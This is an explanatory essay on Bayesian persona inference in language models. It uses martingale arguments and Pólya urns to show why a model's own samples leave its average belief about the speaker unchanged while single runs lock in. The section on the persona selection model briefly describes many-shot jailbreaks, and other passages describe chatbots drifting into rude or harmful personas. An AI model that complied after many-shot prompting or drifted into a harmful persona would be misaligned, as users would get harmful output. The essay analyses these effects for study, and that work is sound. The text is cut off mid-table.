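# Why a language model's own words should not shift its expected persona, and what it means when they do

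## What does it mean for a model to believe something about who is speaking?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop is called autoregressive sampling, and *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a chatbot can be built from it. The user's messages and the model's replies are added to a single text, the context, and the network reads all of it before each new token.

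A model that has written three paragraphs therefore takes them as input when it writes the fourth. In the bare loop, a token the model generated looks the same as one somebody typed. Text also carries evidence about its author. Someone who reads a kind first page of an anonymous letter will expect the second page to be kind too. A language model is reading text it wrote itself, so its own earlier sentences can count as evidence about the character whose sentences come next.

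### Predicting an unknown speaker

Write k for a possible speaker, meaning one of the sources a text might come from: a particular novelist, a customer-service agent, the villain of a story. The speaker is a hidden variable, which stays fixed through the text and which the reader never observes directly. A reader who is unsure of the speaker can still predict the next word, by working out what each candidate would write and averaging the answers with more weight on the likelier candidates:

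p(next | text) = Σₖ P(k | text) × pₖ(next | text)

Here pₖ(next | text) is the probability that speaker k continues the text in a given way, P(k | text) is the probability that k is the speaker given everything so far, and the sum runs over all speakers. Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive. Once the next word has arrived, Bayes' rule revises the weights:

P(k | text, next) = P(k | text) × pₖ(next | text) / p(next | text)

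The divisor is the averaged prediction from the first formula. A speaker who gave the new word a higher probability than the average gains weight, and one who gave it a lower probability loses weight. The weights before a piece of text are the prior, and the weights after it are the posterior.

Take two invented speakers, Hero and Rogue, and let them write in whole turns instead of words. Hero writes a warm turn with probability 0.8 and a cold one with probability 0.2. Rogue writes a warm turn with probability 0.4 and a cold one with probability 0.6. Neither pays any attention to earlier turns. If the reader starts out giving each of them a probability of one half, the first few updates look like this:

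| Turns so far | Probability of Hero | Probability that the next turn is warm |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| warm | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cold | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| warm, warm | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| warm, cold (either order) | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| cold, cold | 0.10 | 0.44 |

A warm turn is twice as likely from Hero as from Rogue, so it doubles the odds that the speaker is Hero. A cold turn is three times as likely from Rogue as from Hero, so it divides those odds by three. One warm turn is only weak evidence for Hero, because Rogue is also warm four times in ten.

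### Why training might produce this

The training objective gives us reason to expect a language model to follow something like Bayes' rule, even though nobody programs the rule in. Developers run the network over existing text and, at each position, penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes the case where each training text was produced by picking a speaker at random and having that speaker write it. In that case, the predictor with the lowest possible average penalty is exactly the mixture above, at every position, with weights given by Bayes' rule. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, would reach that optimum with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation. Real transformers approximate it, and the approximation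 is good in synthetic settings where researchers know the true answer, such as inferring a linear relationship from examples in the prompt.

Text on the internet did not come from a well-defined list of speakers. Without further conditions, the formula fits any model, because we can define a single speaker who writes exactly as the model does and give that speaker probability 1. The claim has content only if an observer can specify the speakers' habits in advance and one set of probabilities over the speakers accounts for many different predictions at once.

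*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets a similar standard for beliefs about matters of fact. It treats a model's responses to many different instructions as depending on one hidden number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief that some statement is true. It also limits how that number can affect action, so that a higher value has to favour one action and a lower value the other. If the hidden number still predicts the behaviour well under those limits, it is useful to describe the model as having a belief. "Belief about the speaker" is likewise a compact description of how a model's predictions fit together, and does not imply that the network has experiences or opinions.

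### Is the belief anywhere inside the model?

Shanahan and colleagues don't commit themselves on this. They compare a chatbot to a person playing twenty questions. The person picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot told to think of an object normally has no particular one in mind, unless it writes one down in hidden notes, and it generates each answer to fit the previous ones. If the player gives up, sees the object and then asks the chatbot to regenerate that last reply, it may name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers. On their account, characters work the same way. A range of characters fits the text so far, and the dialogue narrows that range. They add that this doesn't require the network to represent characters explicitly. On this account, the question of who is speaking has a true answer when a person wrote the text, but when the model is writing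 there may be no such answer for its belief to be right or wrong about.

In small networks, at least, "belief" can refer to something measurable in the network's activations. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on strings from artificial processes whose hidden states they knew. One process had three hidden states and emitted the letters A, B and C. For every string, they calculated the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the three states, then looked for those probabilities in the residual stream, the vector of activations that passes through the network's layers. A linear map from 64 activation values recovered them closely, including the fractal pattern that the ideal probabilities form when plotted. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled which probabilities belonged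 to which string.

A second process gave a sharper test, because several different beliefs about its hidden state lead to the same prediction for the next token. The network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its internal states matched distances between ideal beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than distances between next-token predictions (0.31). So the network carried more information about the hidden state than it needed to predict the next token. These are toy processes, though, and their hidden states change from token to token, whereas a speaker is supposed to stay the same.

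Evidence from large models is less conclusive. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, answer a question about stargazing as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then gave the same model each answer to read under a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant, and recorded each token's surprisal, a measure of how improbable the token was under the model's predictions. Over the first twenty tokens, average surprisal was two to three times what it was under the matching role instruction. By the eightieth token, the gap had shrunk considerably. This would happen if probability shifted from the Assistant to the pirate as pirate talk accumulated, but it would also happen if the model merely picked up vocabulary as it read. G. calls the Bayesian interpretation speculative.

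Other work manipulates the evidence more directly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fills a prompt with examples of a persona's answers, models their effect as Bayesian reweighting, and tests this account in five persona domains. One prediction is that behaviour switches abruptly as examples accumulate, because each example multiplies the odds. If Rogue starts at one in a thousand, four cold turns in a row raise its probability only to about 7.5%, but eight raise it to 87%. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looks for the shift in belief inside the network. Its prompt lists first-person statements from one persona, such as "I don't really care what others think about me", and asks for another. The study treats the belief as a set of mixing weights on internal directions, one per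 persona, and tracks those weights as the list grows.

### From simulators to assistants

The general picture predates these experiments. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) traces it to Janus's 2022 essay "Simulators". On that view, the model is a simulator that can run any character latent in its training text, and the characters are simulacra with goals and opinions that the simulator itself lacks. Cleo Nardo's 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* put this in terms close to the mixture formula, with a prior over all the processes that might generate a text, which a prompt updates "in a roughly-bayesian way".

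The simulator view most directly fits a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The products people talk to have also gone through post-training, in which developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful, accurate and harmless. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a proposal from the AI company Anthropic, applies the simulator view to these models too. It argues that the Assistant is still a character the network simulates, and that this character's traits largely determine how the product behaves.

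The formal version of *The persona selection model* is roughly Bayesian. Pre-training, which produces the base model, teaches it a distribution over personas, including competing hypotheses about whether the Assistant is helpful, rude, or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, raising the weight of hypotheses that predicted the approved reply and lowering the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. An attacker fills the prompt with examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests, and these are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything.

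If post-training only supplied evidence, the mixture formula would still apply to assistants, but with a new prior. Marks and colleagues call this the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view and judge it somewhat too strong. G. and Lindsey give two reasons why post-training might change more than the mixture's weights. First, it usually trains only the Assistant's turns, so the Assistant stops being one character among many. Second, it often selects those turns by criteria other than their probability, such as human ratings or success at a task.

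Training on reward can make the formula fail for Hero and Rogue. Suppose raters like warmth, and training pushes the model to write warm turns with probability 0.95. No belief about Hero and Rogue can produce that number, since a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.4 never exceeds 0.8. A defender of the mixture can add a third, warmer speaker, which pre-training may have supplied. But the new mixture must also predict the model's later turns correctly, after the model has read a few cold ones.

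Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's assistants, an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model likes and a harmful one it dislikes. The model continued the message with its preferred outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time, while its base model typically split about evenly across fifty variants. A model that only predicted the user's words should not show this bias. The Assistant's traits may leak into the other characters, which would be compatible with simulation but not with a clean mixture of separate speakers. Given this result and the evidence that post-trained models react differently to their own text, the mixture is best treated as a hypothesis about assistants that is a reasonable first approximation but can fail.

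### Persistence or direction?

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues study "persona drift", in which a model slips into harmful or bizarre behaviour that is uncharacteristic of its usual persona. In *The Waluigi Effect* (2023), Nardo observed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot would turn rude mid-conversation and, in the published examples, never turned polite again. Nardo conjectured that long enough conversations tend to end with the model playing a bad character.

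Feedback could easily explain why a character persists once it has appeared, but it is much less clear that it could determine which character appears. After writing one slightly cold turn, the model takes it as evidence of Rogue and becomes more likely to write another. In the table above, a single cold turn lowers the chance of warmth from 0.60 to 0.50. But a single warm turn raises it to 0.67, so the same mechanism can also make further warm turns more likely.

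User messages complicate any real case because they come from outside the model, and a hostile user can push it towards Rogue without any feedback. The model's own samples, drawn from its unaltered predictions and returned to it as context, are a simpler case. If the model is an ideal Bayesian, these samples leave its average belief over many conversations where it began. A cold turn shifts the odds towards Rogue by a factor of three, while a warm turn shifts them towards Hero by a factor of only two. But the model writes warm turns more often, six times in ten at first, and the two effects cancel exactly.

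## Why does a model's own output leave its belief unchanged on average?

The balance between warm and cold turns does not depend on the particular numbers in the Hero and Rogue example. Suppose a model writes one turn, x, by sampling from its own prediction p(x), and then updates on what it wrote. Its average belief in speaker k after the update is a sum over all the turns it might write. Each turn contributes the posterior it leads to, weighted by how often the model writes it:

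Average posterior of k = Σₓ p(x) × P(k | x)

Bayes' rule lets us replace P(k | x):

= Σₓ p(x) × [P(k) × pₖ(x) / p(x)]

The p(x) in front is the frequency with which the model writes x. The p(x) underneath is the divisor in Bayes' rule. They are the same number, so they cancel:

= Σₓ P(k) × pₖ(x) = P(k) × Σₓ pₖ(x) = P(k)

The last sum equals 1, because speaker k has to write something. What remains is the prior.

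Suppose Hero and Rogue start at even odds. The model writes a warm turn with probability 0.6, which raises the probability of Hero to 66.7%, and a cold turn with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 25%. The average is 0.6 × 66.7% + 0.4 × 25% = 40% + 10% = 50%. If Hero starts at 90%, the model writes a warm turn 76% of the time, which raises Hero only to 94.7%, and a cold turn 24% of the time, which lowers Hero to 75%. The average is still 90%.

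The probability stays the same on average, but other ways of expressing the same belief, such as odds, may not. In the 50% example, the odds of Hero against Rogue start at 1 and become 2 after a warm turn or 1/3 after a cold one, which averages to 1.33. The odds of Rogue against Hero also rise on average, from 1 to 1.5. Anyone who measured drift in odds could therefore wrongly detect a drift towards either character in a model that has no drift.

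### More than one turn

After the first turn the model has a new belief, and the same derivation applies to the second turn with that belief as the prior. So whatever the first turn was, the expected belief after the second turn equals the belief after the first. The average of that belief over possible first turns is P(k), so the average after two turns is also P(k). This step uses the law of iterated expectations, by which averaging over the second turn and then over the first gives the same answer as averaging over both at once. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of turns. Probabilists call a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value a martingale.

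Over two turns, the model writes two warm turns 40% of the time, which puts the probability of Hero at 80%. It writes one warm and one cold turn 40% of the time, which puts it at 40%, and two cold turns 20% of the time, which puts it at 10%. The weighted average is 32% + 16% + 2%, which is 50% again.

Researchers usually test this on real models by looking at predictions, because a model's belief about speakers cannot be read directly from its output. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider a model that answers the same question repeatedly. It has the martingale property if, given its answers so far, its expected future prediction equals its present one. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give an intuitive reason to expect this. Suppose a model has seen data from half the patients in a drug trial and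 makes up the other half. Everything it knows about the drug comes from its prior and the real patients' data, so the invented data should not change its prediction on average. If it does, the model has created knowledge from nothing, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

For Hero and Rogue, the model's prediction stays the same on average because its belief does, so the average chance of warmth remains 0.6. This requires each speaker to have the same habits at every turn. If both always signed off coldly, the model would predict more coldness near the end of a letter without changing its belief about the writer.

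### When somebody else writes the text

Now let a reader who starts at 50% read one turn from different sources:

| Who writes the turn | Chance of a warm turn | Average belief in Hero afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | 0.8 | 58.3% |
| Rogue | 0.4 | 41.7% |
| The model, from its own prediction | 0.6 | 50.0% |

The updates are the same in all three rows, but their frequencies differ. On average, Hero's text moves belief 8.3 points towards Hero, and Rogue's text moves it equally far towards Rogue. The model's own text is an equal mix of the two, so the movements cancel. With an uneven prior, the movements differ in size, but the mix is weighted by the prior, so they still cancel exactly.

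### Drawing the speaker first

A coin gives another way to see the result.

Suppose a fair coin chooses either Hero or Rogue at the start, and the chosen speaker writes the whole text. The probability of two warm turns in a row is then 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.40. A model that instead samples turn by turn, updating its belief as it goes, writes a warm first turn with probability 0.60 and, if the first is warm, a warm second turn with probability 0.667. The product is also 0.40.

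The match holds for every text. The model's probability for two turns is p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁). Its updated prediction for the second turn contains p(x₁) as a divisor, again from Bayes' rule, so the product reduces to

Σₖ P(k) × pₖ(x₁) × pₖ(x₂ | x₁)

This is the formula for drawing speaker k with probability P(k) and keeping to that speaker. The same holds for longer texts, so no number of texts would be enough to tell which of the two procedures produced them. The coin picks Hero in half of the runs, and the text reveals the result only gradually. A single run can therefore end with near-certainty about one character (lock-in) while the average probability of Hero over all runs stays at 50%.

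Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, derive the equivalence starting from a model that has no list of speakers. If the probability the model gives to a sequence never depends on the order of its items, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that there is a hidden variable whose value, once known, makes the items independent. Generating more items from the model then amounts to drawing a value of that variable from the posterior. Ye and Namkoong apply this to whole units such as documents or question-and-answer pairs. The theorem doesn't apply to words within a sentence, because their order matters.

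### Conservation of expected evidence

The same rule applies to anyone who learns from evidence. Before someone looks at the evidence, the expected value of their later belief must equal their present belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gave this rule its popular name and illustrates it with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. The accusers took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches take care to seem virtuous. An accuser who reasons this way expects to become more confident whatever he learns. The laws of probability don't allow this, because if a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a bad life has to be evidence against it.

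People can make the same mistake when explaining persona drift, by arguing that a cold turn reveals Rogue and that a warm turn also points to Rogue because a manipulator would start out charming. Either inference can be right for some choice of speakers, but they can't both be right for the same prior and the same two possible turns.

*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the rule to look for models that entrench their existing opinions, by checking whether the starting belief predicts the direction of the change in belief. It describes the rule as the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality. But following the rule isn't enough to show that a model reads evidence properly, because a model whose belief never changed would also follow it.

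The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related principle, Reflection, in 1984. In the version discussed in *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009), an agent's present confidence in a claim should equal the confidence they expect to have later. In one well-known counterexample, you are certain that you will take a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms, yet you should not be 99% confident of it now. Briggs therefore requires Reflection only of agents who are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and on true evidence. The drug violates one condition or the other, depending on whether it distorts your reasoning or gives you false evidence.

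*Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) writes a general version of Reflection as a sum over possible pieces of evidence, each weighted by the agent's present confidence that it will turn up. This matches the first line of the derivation above, but the weights mean something different for a model. A person's weights are opinions about what will happen, and they can be wrong. If a reader gives Hero 50% but all the letters in fact come from Hero, the reader expects no change on average, yet their confidence in Hero drifts upward. When a model samples from itself, its prediction also sets the actual frequencies, so the expected value is the real average over many runs. This holds even if the model's beliefs are wrong. If it starts a nursery story giving Rogue an absurd 90%, its own output will still leave Rogue at 90% on average.

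### Are a model's own words evidence at all?

One could object that the model shouldn't update on its own output at all, just as a detective who forges a letter learns nothing about the suspect by reading it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) develops this objection for models that learn to imitate an expert and then act in the expert's place.

The smallest example from Ortega and colleagues has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without seeing where the prize was, learns correctly that the expert opens each box half the time and always wins. When the model acts, it picks a box at random, because it predicts each box with equal probability. It then treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, so it predicts with certainty that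 the prize is in that box, when the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

Their remedy is to treat the model's actions as interventions. An observation is evidence about what caused it, but opening a box without knowing where the prize is gives you no evidence about the prize's location. In the notation of causal inference, P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) stays at one half, while ordinary conditioning treats the choice of box as an observation and gives 1. The model should learn only from what happens after it acts.

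Ortega and colleagues also ran both methods on a simulated gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The imitated expert pulled the best arm 60% of the time. They show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. With ordinary conditioning, the model pulled the same wrong arm nineteen times in one run and won only five rewards, mostly repeated a different wrong arm in another, and happened to find the best arm in the third. With interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. Six runs are weak statistical evidence, but they make the mechanism clear. Under ordinary conditioning, the model treated its own early guesses as evidence that they were right.

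Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a version of this problem for language models in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. In their example, a model asked who wrote a paper guesses "Maxwell", then continues as though it had read the name somewhere. They extend the problem to the agent's identity, because a model trained on many agents also learns to infer which one is acting from what it does. The essay *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* argues that post-training can make the problem with factual guesses worse by teaching the model that its side of the text comes from an expert, which makes its guesses look like stronger evidence.

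The changes in belief still cancel out on average. In the box example, the model becomes certain of box 1 in half of the runs and of box 2 in the other half, so its average belief in box 1 remains one half, even though its certainty in each run is unjustified.

If a model treated its own words as interventions, its belief would also stay at 50%, because the model would never update it. But it would produce different texts. Every turn would be warm with probability 0.6 regardless of the turns before it, so two warm turns in a row would have probability 0.36 instead of 0.40. Over a long text, about 60% of turns would be warm, which matches neither Hero (80%) nor Rogue (40%). A model meant to write as one person has to let its earlier words guide its later ones.

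Whether that counts as a delusion depends on what the words are about. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice of box came first and determined where the prize went, ordinary conditioning would be correct. A character in a story that only the model is writing looks more like this case. Nobody decided on Hero before the first turn, just as nobody had picked an object in Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions. The paper's real author is different, because a fact outside the text makes "Maxwell" true or false.

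Outside facts also affect the average once they determine some of the model's input. The gambling machine paid out according to which arm was really best, whatever the model believed, and a user replies according to the user's own habits. Those inputs don't arrive at the frequencies the model predicts, so the proof covers only text that the model samples itself.

Training can also change what a model infers from its own actions. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on games in which experts opened a padlock with fifteen switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had a random setting that only the experts knew. The trained model expected its own guesses to succeed, as if it had known the code. Further training on its own games, with failures labeled as such, reduced the measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. A language model trained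 on its own output may likewise give its own words less weight than someone else's.

### What the proof requires

Three conditions do the work in the derivation:

1. The text comes from the model's own prediction, unaltered. This makes the p(x) in front a true frequency. A program that discards unlikely words before sampling breaks the condition, and so does a person who edits the reply.
2. The model updates with the same likelihoods it used to predict. The pₖ(x) in Bayes' rule must be the ones that went into p(x), or the divisor no longer matches the frequency. A model that writes cold turns as often as Hero and Rogue would, but overreacts when it reads them back, fails here.
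3. The speaker is fixed in advance. If Hero can turn into Rogue halfway through, the average belief about who wrote the opening still stays put, but the belief about who is speaking now can move in a foreseeable direction.

Breaking a condition removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily cause drift, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The proof still holds if the speakers respond to earlier turns, with pₖ(x | text) replacing pₖ(x). It also holds if the prior is badly wrong, or if the list of speakers omits everyone who ever wrote a real text.

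## Why does a text still settle on one character?

A constant average allows lock-in but doesn't require it, because belief in Hero could also stay near 50% in every run. An ideal Bayesian does lock in when the possible speakers write differently. An urn of coloured balls is the simplest process in which feedback makes each run settle without moving the average.

### The Pólya urn

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, you draw a ball at random, then return it along with another ball of the same colour. George Pólya, who published this scheme with Eggenberger in 1923, used it to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things. Every red draw makes red more likely next time, much as every cold turn makes another cold turn more likely.

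After the first draw, red makes up either two thirds or one third of the urn, with equal probability, so its expected share is still one half. The same is true from any starting point. If the urn holds r red and b blue balls, the expected share of red after the next draw is

r/(r+b) × (r+1)/(r+b+1) + b/(r+b) × r/(r+b+1) = r/(r+b)

The first product covers a red draw and the second a blue one. The share of red is therefore a martingale.

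Within a run, the share of red balls soon steadies, because a new ball matters much less among a thousand than among three. But the value it settles on differs from run to run. With one red and one blue ball at the start, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so a share below 10% is as likely as one between 45% and 55%. This is because after n draws, the number of reds drawn is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n. After two draws, for example, the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the chance of two blues is also 1/3, and the remaining 1/3 is the chance of one of each.

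If the urn starts with a red and b blue balls, the final share of red balls follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density at x is proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1−x)ᵇ⁻¹. Its mean is a/(a+b), the starting share. Starting with three red balls and one blue gives a mean of 75%, but red still ends up below one half in one run out of eight. Starting with thirty red and ten blue gives the same mean, but the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points instead of 19.

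Pemantle (2007) remarks in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation before they understand that the limit is random. Researchers in many fields have rediscovered the effect, and economists call it "lock-in".

### How an urn learns the bias of a coin

The order of the draws does not affect their probability. Red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and blue, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The denominators match because the urn gains one ball after each draw, and the numerators are the same numbers in a different order. A sequence with this property is called exchangeable.

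De Finetti's theorem therefore applies, and it guarantees a hidden variable behind any infinite sequence of this kind. For the urn, the hidden variable is the bias of a coin. If we pick p at random from Beta(a, b) and then repeatedly toss a coin that lands red with probability p, every sequence of colours has the same probability as it does with the urn. The share of red in each run settles at that run's p.

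Suppose a statistician watches such a coin without knowing p and starts out considering every value equally likely. After k reds in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) that the next toss is red. After k reds in n draws, an urn that started with one ball of each colour holds k+1 red balls out of n+2, so its share of red equals the statistician's prediction at every step.

The urn produces each draw from the current prediction, not by tossing a coin, yet each long record of draws looks like a record of tosses of a real coin. Similarly, a model that samples turn by turn writes as though a speaker had been chosen at random at the start.

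### From a share of balls to a speaker

The share of red balls corresponds to a prediction, such as the chance that the next turn is warm, not to the probability of Hero. The urn differs from the Hero and Rogue example because its p can take any value between 0 and 1, while the chance of warmth can only settle at Hero's 0.8 or Rogue's 0.4. The probability of Hero goes to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

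The steps also differ in size. The thousandth draw from the urn hardly changes the share, but a cold turn divides the odds of Hero by three no matter how late it comes, so a reader can quickly become certain who is speaking. The table starts from 50% and gives the probability of Hero when each speaker produces warm turns at exactly their usual rate.

| Turns so far | Belief in Hero if 80% were warm | Belief in Hero if 40% were warm |
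|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 13% |
| 10 | 97% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.05% |

Some urns do behave like this. In a variant that Pemantle describes, the number of balls added can change from draw to draw. If each draw doubles the contents of the urn, the share of red is still a martingale, but it ends at 0 or 1. The outcome depends on the ratio of each batch to the urn's contents before the batch is added. If the squares of these ratios add up to infinity, the share of one colour tends to 1. In the ordinary Pólya urn, the ratios shrink like 1/n, so the sum of their squares is finite.

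### Why belief has to stop moving

The martingale convergence theorem implies that a martingale confined to a fixed range settles down with probability 1. To see why, suppose a trader can buy and sell a share whose price in dollars always equals the probability of Hero. The expected next price is always the present price, so no trading rule makes a profit on average. A trader who buys whenever the price falls below 40 cents and sells whenever it rises above 60 cents gains at least 20 cents on each completed round, and loses at most 40 cents on a last purchase that never recovers. The average profit can therefore be zero only if the average number of completed rounds is at most two. The same argument works for any two price levels, so the price cannot swing back and forth forever.

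Belief can converge without reaching certainty. If Hero and Rogue wrote in exactly the same way, belief would stay at 50%. But when they differ as in the example, belief cannot settle at 50%, because the next turn will move it by at least 17 points. It can settle only at 0% or 100%, where a further turn makes no difference. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) states the general form of this result, which is due to the mathematician Joseph Doob. If a source is picked from the prior and then produces independent items, and no two sources have the same distribution, the posterior converges to certainty about the source that was picked.

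The average final belief in Hero must equal the starting belief. Every final belief is either 0 or 1, so the average is the fraction of runs that end at 1. Hero therefore wins in a share of runs equal to Hero's starting probability, which is half of the runs at 50% and nine in ten at 90%. A villain who starts at 1% takes over in one run in a hundred. The same holds in the middle of a run, so if Hero has reached 95%, Rogue will still win in 5% of the possible continuations.

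Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, base a statistical method on this result. In their simplest example, they drew ten numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 2 and estimated the mean as 1.84. They then generated 1,000 more numbers from the model's own predictions, updating the model after each one, and repeated this many times. The estimate levelled off at a different value in each run, and the spread of those values closely matched the posterior given by the ten real numbers. The generated numbers only turned the existing uncertainty into one definite answer per run.

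For a conversation, the starting point is the belief after reading the prompt. If a user's opening message raises the probability of Rogue from 1% to 30%, and the model then continues alone, the text settles on Rogue in 30% of runs. This assumes the model can use the whole text, since limited memory changes the outcome.

*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) points out that the theorem guarantees convergence to the true source only for a set of sources with prior probability 1. Someone reading another person's letters may therefore encounter an author for whom the guarantee fails. When a model reads its own samples, this failure has probability zero, because its text has the same distribution as text from a source drawn from that prior.

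Exchangeability isn't essential either. Fong and colleagues also allow conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.) sequences, in which every future item has the same distribution given the past. Under this condition, a model's forecast for the next answer must equal its forecast for the answer after that. For a model that keeps answering one question, Kim and colleagues show that this condition is equivalent to the martingale property, so the model's predictions settle in each run. They need not settle on certainty about one answer, just as the urn need not end up all red.

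### How far can belief travel on the way?

In a run that ends in certainty, the belief has to move, but the average amount of movement is limited. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief at each step. Uncertainty is P(1−P), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty.

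For Hero and Rogue, a warm first turn moves belief by 1/6 and a cold one moves it by 1/4. The expected squared movement is 0.6 × 0.0278 + 0.4 × 0.0625 = 0.0417. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.222 after a warm turn or 0.1875 after a cold one. The expected uncertainty after the turn is therefore 0.2083, a fall of 0.0417, which equals the expected squared movement.

The proof is one line of algebra. If belief goes from P to P′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2P − 1)(P − P′). The first factor is known before the step, and the second averages zero for a martingale, so the product averages zero.

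When runs end in certainty, all of the initial uncertainty disappears, so total movement must average the starting value of P(1−P). That is 0.25 from even odds and 0.0099 for a speaker who starts at 1%. Repeated large reversals are therefore rare. Augenblick and Rabin show that, from even odds, total movement exceeds 2.69 in at most 5% of runs. A swing from 25% to 75% or back adds 0.25, so at most 5% of runs could contain eleven such swings. A model that kept swinging between Hero and Rogue would fail this test even if its average belief never changed.

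People often fail this test. When Augenblick and Rabin applied it to thousands of forecasters predicting geopolitical events, they found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. In large sports betting markets, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after they removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

The test is poorly suited to finding a drift towards a particular character, though. When P is exactly 50%, the factor 2P − 1 is zero, so the difference is also zero whatever happens next. A model that always moved from 50% to 40% on its first turn would pass at that step. Detecting this kind of drift requires comparing the average belief before and after directly.

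#### The information limit

The same accounting works if we replace P(1−P) with entropy, the average surprise of a distribution. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, for two equally likely speakers and ln 1,000, or about 6.9, for 1,000.

The information a text gives about its speaker is the average amount by which it lowers this entropy. Entropy can't fall below zero, so no text, however long, can give more information than the prior entropy. The first turn from Hero or Rogue gives 0.086 nats, about an eighth of the available 0.69. With 1,000 speakers, a text of 1,000 turns can give at most 0.0069 nats per turn on average.

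This also limits how much more predictable the text can become. Before the first turn, the entropy of the model's prediction is 0.673 nats. Once the speaker is known, it averages 0.587 nats per turn, because Rogue is exactly as predictable as the initial mixture and Hero is more predictable. Learning who is speaking can lower the average entropy by at most that difference. The total extra surprise from not knowing the speaker, over the whole text, is at most the entropy of the prior over speakers. Measured changes in entropy that exceed these limits need another explanation.

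#### How often can an unlikely speaker come close?

The final frequencies don't show how often an unlikely speaker looks dominant for a while and then fades. Doob's maximal inequality gives an upper limit. If a martingale is never negative, its chance of ever reaching a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level. So a speaker who starts at 1% will reach 50% at some point in at most 0.01/0.50 = 2% of runs.

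We can see why by stopping each run as soon as the speaker reaches 50% and letting the others continue. This stopping rule uses only the text so far, so the average remains 1%. If a fraction q of runs reach 50%, they contribute at least 0.5q to the average. So 0.5q is at most 0.01, and q is at most 0.02.

The 2% limit holds for texts of any length, but it still allows many cases in a product with many users. In a million conversations that met the conditions of the proof, up to 20,000 could reach the point where the villain was as likely as all the other characters combined. A collection of striking transcripts is therefore weak evidence of drift unless we also know how many conversations it came from and how likely the villain was at the start.

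### When reinforcement is too strong or too weak

In a Pólya urn, the average share of each colour stays constant because the chance of drawing a colour equals its current share. Other rules break this equality. Suppose the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to some power of the number of balls of that colour. A power of 1 gives the Pólya urn. The table starts with two red balls and one blue, so red's share is 66.7%.

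| Power | Chance of drawing red | Expected share of red afterwards | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 64.6% | the colours become equal |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | a random share between 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 70.0% | one colour takes every draw after some point |

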